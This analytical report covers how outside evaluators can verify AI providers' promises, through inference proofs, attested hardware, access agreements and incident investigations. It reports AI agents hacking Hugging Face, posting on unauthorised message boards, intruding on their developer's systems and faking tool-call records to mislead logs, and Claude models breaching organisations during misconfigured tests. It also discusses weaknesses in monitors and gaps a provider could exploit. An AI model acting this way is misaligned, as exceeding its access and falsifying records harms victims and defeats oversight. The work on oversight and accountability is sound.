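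Song tries to avoid both this requirement and the mismatch with real servers. The provider commits to the weights, the number formats, the hidden prompts and the rule for choosing tokens. It runs the model normally, and a background program then proves a random sample of the computation, with a tolerance for rounding. If half the computation is bad, the chance that 40 random samples all miss it is about one in a trillion. Song uses 105 in each of three groups, because a dishonest provider could keep making proofs until the samples missed the bad computation. With 105, the provider's chance of success would be less than one in a trillion even after $2^{64}$ attempts.

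These default settings are designed to catch providers that save money by using a cheaper model. Song acknowledges that a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315, and proving would take more than six times as long. Even a 10% threshold might not be enough for an evaluator, because a provider that wants to look safe could turn dangerous help into a refusal by changing a few tokens at the start of an answer. Song explicitly excludes protection against such small changes when the provider has also done the full computation.

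The proof doesn't cover separate safety classifiers or summaries of the model's reasoning either, unless the provider makes further commitments for them. Song, an independent researcher, tested the system mainly on small models, including Qwen3-0.6B. Song also lists part of the zero-knowledge argument for the newest version as unfinished.

### What an evaluator could verify in one session

The table assumes a favourable case in which nobody has broken the hardware and the evaluator has been able to inspect the software.

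| Promise | What the evaluator can observe | What attestation or a proof adds | What rests on contract or inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The session used the agreed model | The name in the response; statistical changes over time | The weights match an agreed hash or commitment | Whether that value belongs to the model the public gets |
| Settings and filters were as agreed | Its own settings; blocked answers | The software, hidden prompt and token-selection rule match agreed values | Filters that run outside the measured software |
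| The evaluator got the same treatment as others | Differences between its own account and a blind one | The evaluator and the public see the same measurement | Whether all public traffic goes to attested machines |
| The log is complete | Its own requests and any receipts | The software writes an entry before it releases an answer | Requests that take another route; storage of the log |
| No person read the prompts | Nothing | The software has no login and doesn't export readable text | Whether the operator has tampered with the hardware |
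| Nobody trained on the prompts | At most, suspiciously good results from a later model | The provider never gets the readable text; a proof can cover one training run | Text the provider got in other ways; other training runs |
| The provider deleted the prompts | Nothing | The keys exist only in the enclave and disappear when it stops | Any copies outside the enclave |
| The quota was as agreed | Errors, the stated allowance and the speed achieved | Which quota rule the software contains | Enough computing capacity, and no interference |

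Attestation helps most with privacy, where the evaluator can otherwise observe almost nothing. It adds little for quotas, because the machine's operator still controls the power and network connection and can delay requests before they reach the enclave or switch the enclave off. In OpenMined's design, whichever side launches the enclave can shut it down.

Attested software could help prevent missing log entries by withholding each answer until its entry had been written. But an enclave may have to store the log on an ordinary disk, and the operator could replace that disk's contents with an older copy. The Merkle roots and receipts described earlier would reveal the substitution.

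An evaluator can check that it is treated the same as other users only if it can see what the software does. A program could handle requests from the evaluator's account differently and still have the same measurement for everyone. If the developer has hidden that part of the code, matching measurements prove very little about equal treatment.

Proofs of training are meant to show that a model came from a declared training run. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports the resources that such proofs require for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Even if a proof showed that one model's training data didn't include the evaluator's questions, the provider could have trained another, undisclosed model on them. Reuel and colleagues list training data verification and verifiable audits among the open problems in technical AI governance.

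### Why a transcript can't show that nobody kept a copy

Suppose that two providers run the agreed model. Provider A deletes the evaluator's 500 questions after answering, while Provider B copies them to another disk in the background. Both produce the same kind of transcript $T$, so for any test $V$ that the evaluator applies to it,

$$\Pr[V(T_A) = \text{accept}] = \Pr[V(T_B) = \text{accept}]$$

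Any test that accepts the honest provider will accept the dishonest one equally often. A signed promise of deletion doesn't distinguish them, because both can sign it. A proof of inference doesn't either, because both ran the agreed model.

A verifier can prove that a very small device has erased its memory by filling the entire memory with random data and asking for it back, since the random data leaves no room for the old contents. This works only if the verifier knows how much memory there is, and a data centre could always have another disk that the verifier doesn't know about.

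Attestation addresses this problem by adding evidence beyond the questions and answers. It shows that the readable text existed only inside the enclave, and that the software there had no way to send it out. The operator can still copy the encrypted traffic and memory, but can't read either without the keys. This conclusion depends on several assumptions, including that the operator can't extract the keys. If it can, Provider B can again keep a readable copy without the evaluator noticing.

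### Physical attacks and trust in the chip maker

Researchers published several physical attacks on trusted hardware in 2025. Schnabl and colleagues cite one that uses memory aliasing, which makes two addresses refer to the same place in memory. Such attacks generally require physically tampering with the machine. A bank that rents a server may not worry much about this, because the cloud company has little reason to attack its customers. In an AI evaluation, however, the provider may own the machine and is one of the parties that the evaluator wants protection from.

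The evaluator can reduce this risk by insisting on a data centre that belongs to neither side. It can also reject reports from chips with outdated firmware, since the reports include their firmware version. Updates don't necessarily fix physical weaknesses, though, and a new attack might exist for some time before anyone publishes it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several brands of hardware, so that readers can choose which signature to trust. That makes the result harder to fake, but it makes the questions and the weights less safe, because breaking any one brand would expose them.

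Enclaves also depend on the chip maker. If it loses control of its certification keys or gives them away, whoever has them can sign reports for enclaves that don't exist. Trask and colleagues accept this dependence, but argue that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to work together to cheat. They add that the chip's closed firmware is the same for every customer, so an operator can't use it to target one evaluator.

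The argument is stronger when the companies involved are independent of each other. In the Cambridge prototype, Amazon supplied both the cloud and the enclave technology, so it could have cheated on its own. Song's approach doesn't require trust in a chip maker and could in principle work with chips that lack enclaves, such as Google's TPUs, but it requires much more computing.

### The attested model and the model on sale

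An attested audit shows which model was tested, but the provider could then sell a different one. Schnabl and colleagues designed a safeguard against this. When a member of the public later uses the model, a new enclave looks up the audit in the public log, hashes the weights it has received and stops if the hashes don't match. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the answer to the audited model and that model's score.

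This would close the gap for customers served this way, if their software checks the statements. But it would require the provider to run its public service on attested hardware, which none of the four companies in Ansari's survey offers through its model API.

The design also allows an audit of a compressed copy when the full model is too large for the enclave. The enclave compresses the model and signs a statement linking the two versions. The statement proves that the copy came from the full model, but not that the two behave the same way. In the paper's experiment, the compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU, and compression could also remove a dangerous ability that the full model has.

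Model updates cause a similar difficulty even when the provider is honest. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so comparing hashes doesn't show whether the change matters. A provider that updates its model every week would need either a new audit each time or an agreement with the evaluator about which changes are too small to require one.

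## What evaluators report and what real evaluations show

Evaluators have had to rely on written agreements, except in a few pilots that used trusted hardware. These agreements set out who may test a model, under what limits, and what the evaluator may publish. Researchers and regulators have proposed minimum terms, but in late 2026 companies were still negotiating different terms with each evaluator.

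### Minimum terms on paper

Bucknall and Trager interviewed AI researchers and reviewed published safety research for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023) to find out what access the published studies had depended on. They found that a lack of access often limited research, and that access needs varied greatly between fields. They recommended that companies offer "research APIs".

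Access was still uneven in January 2026, when Charnock and colleagues proposed their three levels. Some outside evaluators got no access before a model's release, some got less than a week, and others had more than 20 business days. Less than a week would be far too short for the 17-day evaluation in the earlier example.

Under Appendix 3.4 of the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, companies that sign the Code promise evaluation teams "appropriate" access, which can include activations, gradients, logits, raw reasoning and a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also promise relevant information, enough computing power and enough time, and the appendix gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most evaluations. The appendix gives no number for quotas, and because the Code doesn't define "appropriate" access, a company can argue that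 a particular test needs only final answers.

Another part of the Code covers outside testing after release. Companies may not train on evaluators' questions and answers without permission. They also may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. Technical retaliation would presumably include suspending an account.

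People who test safeguards without a contract worry about having their accounts suspended, because their requests look like an attacker's. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) described researchers who feared losing their accounts or facing legal action, and proposed that companies promise not to suspend or take legal action against people who do safety research in good faith. The safe harbour that Brundage and colleagues suggested for auditors follows the same idea.

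This promise is hard to keep automatically because a gateway can't detect whether a user is acting in good faith. If researchers register in advance, the provider can exempt their accounts from automatic suspension, but it then knows which accounts are theirs and could treat them differently. If they don't register, the software may suspend them on the first day, and they have to appeal. A two-week appeal would use up half of an evaluation planned for 20 working days.

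METR's own proposal, made in October 2026, dealt mainly with evaluators working inside a company. According to Reuters, it asked developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication of assessments, and to be open about access limits and redactions.

### Early versions, raw reasoning and internal monitors

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes this work as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the US and UK government institutes as outside testers. It also said that assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model (copies saved during training) and the final launch candidates. Testing the launch candidates matters because further training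 can change a model's behaviour, so a result from an early checkpoint may not hold for the released version.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose in the public version.

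Evaluators have also begun to test systems that API customers cannot reach. METR's *Updates* (2026) list two three-week exercises on companies' internal monitoring of their own AI agents. In the first, published in March, a METR employee tested Anthropic's monitors. In the second, published in October, another person from METR and someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, which suggests that even one or two people can find weaknesses in a few weeks inside a company.

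### METR's desks at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters reported that they had roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question these in public as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. Anthropic is developing the arrangement as the highest of three tiers:

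| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator named in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrowly scoped investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge redactions publicly | None |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

The ban on architecture could lead evaluators to trust a model's chain of thought too much. If a design let a model do much of its reasoning without writing it down, the chain of thought would be poorer evidence of what the model was planning, and an evaluator who didn't know about the design might not realize this. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that disputes and redactions had resulted when trade secrets also bore on risk.

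An evaluator working inside the company might also be able to help check promises that nobody can verify through an API, for example by reading the software that deletes old prompts or checking which settings a test account actually had. But the terms that Reuters describes don't mention such checks, and because they exclude customer data, METR would not be able to open stored conversations to see whether old ones were gone.

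SecureBio has much less freedom. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review. That gives SecureBio an incentive to be gentle, whether or not Anthropic intends it. Outside experts told Reuters they were concerned about independence more generally, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

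METR published reviews of two other parts of the August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. It had published several reviews of Anthropic's reports before it had an office there, so these two reviews don't show how much the new access added.

### OpenAI's four agreements

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce evaluate AI models for safety risks, and Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of models.

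| Assessor | Subject | Access | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Relevant code and datasets, training results with available reasoning, queries to checkpoints | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI selects |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of monitoring is planned | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, monitoring records | One training run; narrower than METR's own proposal |
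| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Models, safety documents and researchers | Only those that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. The records of these attempts could contain misbehaviour that never shows up in an ordinary test, because the model may have tried something thousands of times during training that it rarely does afterwards.

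OpenAI tailors access to each assessment. According to its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and monitoring systems. The announcement also links the programme to a voluntary accord with the White House in which AI companies agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls.

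When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model. Goodfire's work comes closest to that kind of access, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire plans to publish what it learns, so outsiders may get some benefit.

Apollo disclosed the most detailed terms. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, and Apollo will publish two reports that include the questions it couldn't assess. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates security risks or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to conceal data just because they are unfavourable. OpenAI may also ask for redactions, including of evidence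 behind Apollo's conclusions, but Apollo can explain how a redaction affects those conclusions.

Conversations come under a stricter rule. Apollo can't publish anything based on what employees say unless it establishes the finding independently or OpenAI provides a "formal attestation", which here means a statement from the company, not a hardware attestation. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in August. If Apollo has the monitoring records for August, it can look for the gap and report it, subject to redactions. If those records fall outside the agreed period, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can publicly report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. The value of an interview therefore depends heavily on which logs the evaluator can read.

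### Critics of the agreements, and OpenAI's reply

Many of the critics object that this isn't employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

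Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for an outside investigation that summer, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly withdrawing. OpenAI had fired him and two other employees who worked on safety, which may have biased him, but he also knows better than most how the company deals with outside investigators.

Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team. It also found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

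OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list, and that there is a process for obtaining statements about things they have learned informally.

The critics seem right that the agreements fall short of the September promise. A new employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and had no Slack would struggle to do the job. Slack messages are particularly useful to an evaluator because employees didn't write them with an evaluator in mind. But they also contain personal matters and legal advice, so a company has reasons to restrict them even if it has nothing to hide. Mowshowitz fairly notes that the agreements are still welcome progress and that OpenAI made them voluntarily, with credible partners. The four assessors will see far more than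 an API customer does.

### Redactions and what readers can learn

Redactions do less damage if an independent reviewer has read the original. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models and concluded that the company's reasons for the redactions justified them on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately. Anthropic also let METR read the unredacted version of its later report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed that report and assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons. The review also tried to indicate where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions.

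A reader still has to trust METR, but that is easier than trusting a company to judge its own omissions. The check works best when the evaluator is also allowed to say that it disagrees, as Anthropic's October terms explicitly permit.

OpenAI had wider powers over the outside investigation into its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt could describe the general scope and terms of their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI had over 100 quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. They stated at the front that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing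 else important to their conclusions.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* depended on OpenAI, as Wijk and colleagues admit. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They also knew that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and they say this concern influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the report's LessWrong post argued that nobody should call such a report independent, because OpenAI could redact what it disliked or refuse access in future. That objection goes too far if it means that OpenAI controlled the findings, since the published report is often unflattering to OpenAI.

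Selective publication causes a further problem that redaction statements can't fix. Suppose evaluators complete 20 assessments and find a serious problem in ten of them. If companies allow publication of all ten reassuring reports but only five of the others, only a third of the 15 published reports describe a serious problem. A reader who counted them would underestimate the risk, even if every report were accurate.

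Case reports are better evidence of what is possible. OpenAI gave outsiders raw reasoning from more than a thousand agent runs after the attack, so other companies will find it harder to argue that nobody can share such data safely. But this single case can't show that OpenAI would do the same for a less trusted evaluator, or after an incident that the public hadn't heard about.

### Six days with the Hugging Face logs

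In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test of the models' hacking skills. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening. OpenAI's systems recorded most of what the agents did, which gave the later investigation plenty of material but didn't prevent the attack.

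On 28 July, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises. The next day, METR and Redwood reached an agreement with OpenAI for an initial two-day visit, which fell short of the standard METR had proposed.

| Access that METR proposed | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
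| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, most of them missing a little activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

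OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model after the incident, so even its own researchers couldn't use it. That is a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it also kept anyone outside the company from testing whether the model would do the same thing again.

OpenAI chose the period in scope, 26 June to 13 July. The agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July. Both were out of scope, as was the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

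The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. For the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way will probably make agents look more hostile than they were on average. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back for a third visit in August and provided 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that used the main message board. The three visits took six days in total.

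To check how complete the records were, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim. Even if they had traced every message, up to about 3% of the total could still have come from agents outside the dataset, because

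$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$$

The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions, a basic field that a request log should contain. They gave only approximate start and end times for each run. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the action times given limits on time and computing. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

### Too much to read

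Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged five million, the 1,300 transcripts would total 6.5 billion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 160 years to read them all. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading.

At first the evaluators could use 40 million tokens a minute, four times Anthropic's highest standard limit for Claude Opus 5.5 that December. OpenAI later raised this to 180 million and then 400 million. At the highest rate, software could use 6.5 billion tokens in about 16 minutes. After the evaluators triggered OpenAI's cyberattack filters, OpenAI turned the filters off for them. They estimate they used about \$400,000 of free credits in all. An evaluator on an ordinary account could not have done the same work in six days.

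The AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow. One agent missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two datasets. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but they expect other errors remain.

It was also awkward that the analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered about 5% of the attacking agents. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it described a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project without making clear that the agent had disguised the change as something harmless. They found no case of the model lying to them, but couldn't rule it out. Having another company's model read some of the transcripts would have been a useful check, although OpenAI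 might not have wanted to send them to a competitor.

### Records that the agents could change

At least 96 transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked, so that the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. One entry shows a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found only obvious, small-scale tests of this kind, but they point out that more skilful fakes would have been harder to detect.

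A hash chain would only have preserved these false entries. A second record kept outside the machine the agent controlled, such as a network traffic log, could have exposed them.

A published Merkle root could have helped with the message board, though. By 19 July, the agents had gained administrator rights on the system that stored the board's messages. OpenAI didn't copy the messages until 20 July, so the agents could have edited or deleted old ones first. The investigators think this is unlikely, since they saw no agent succeed in deleting a message and could see little reason for one to try. If OpenAI had stored an hourly root of the board's contents somewhere the agents couldn't reach, the investigators could have tested for later changes directly.

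OpenAI's own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings. Wijk and colleagues didn't see the report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. But the two reports aren't fully independent, because both rely on data from OpenAI's systems and OpenAI used the outside investigation in its analysis.

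### A stolen key at the evaluator

Evaluators can also lose control of their access. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes the organisation's precautions as of 17 February. Staff log in with hardware keys, and an internal proxy checks authorisation for every request to a model. Only researchers working on an evaluation can see an unreleased model's answers, and they refer to the model by a code name such as "playful-panda".

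In March, someone stole an API key from METR. A researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine behind a login page, but a flaw in the researcher's AI-written app silently turned the login off and left the machine open to the internet for several days (METR, 2026). The attacker got the key by asking one of the agents for it, and used about \$600,000 worth of credits over three weeks.

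The stolen key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attacker reached no sensitive information. METR's internal proxy and hardware keys didn't help, because the stolen key worked from outside METR's systems. An address allowlist at the provider could have limited the attacker to the hijacked machine.

METR didn't notice the theft sooner partly because it was used to running huge tests and getting spurious rate-limit errors. The credits were free, so METR received no bill, and at the time nobody could set a spending limit on this kind of key. Even a generous limit might have stopped this theft within days. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and made its credentials expire sooner.

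A second incident in May involved data that had already left the developers' systems. An independent security researcher reported a bug in METR's public website for viewing transcripts that could expose unpublished results. The website's database was supposed to hold only results from less sensitive models, but METR had accidentally included some from the sensitive category, which covers unreleased models and hidden reasoning. Attackers were probing METR's systems at the time, though METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug.

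METR's post is unusually candid about the organization's own mistakes, which makes it more believable than a general assurance of good security. METR shared the post with several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes. These incidents suggest that theft of evaluators' access may be a larger risk than what evaluators themselves might do with it, which developers have often focused on.

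### Beyond the gateway

The gateway's controls cannot contain the machine on which an evaluator runs its test. In a test of hacking skills, the model writes a command as text, the gateway sends the text to the evaluator, and the evaluator's software runs the command on a test machine. If that machine has an open internet connection, the command can reach a real company's systems.

The provider's filters could stop some of these commands, but a test of dangerous abilities usually needs the filters off. A quota doesn't help much either, since one command may be enough to cause harm. The request log would contain the command, but a reader might not be able to tell whether the address in it belonged to a practice target or a real one.

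Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed the breaches that July and traced them to misconfigured evaluations going back to April. OpenAI also disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during outside evaluators' cyber tests, which used reduced safeguards. In one case, the UK's AI Security Institute was running its tests with internet access. ITPro named the testing firm Irregular as the source of misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

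An evaluator can reduce this risk by disconnecting the test machine from the internet or letting it contact only a short list of addresses. Even a narrow exception can be dangerous. In July, OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they could all install software from a shared internal store, and they used it to leave each other messages.

Developers could make such restrictions a condition of access to a model without safeguards, and ask to see the test environment's settings before the first request. The evaluator should also log every connection the test machine makes, because after an incident the provider's request log can show which command the model wrote but not where that command connected.
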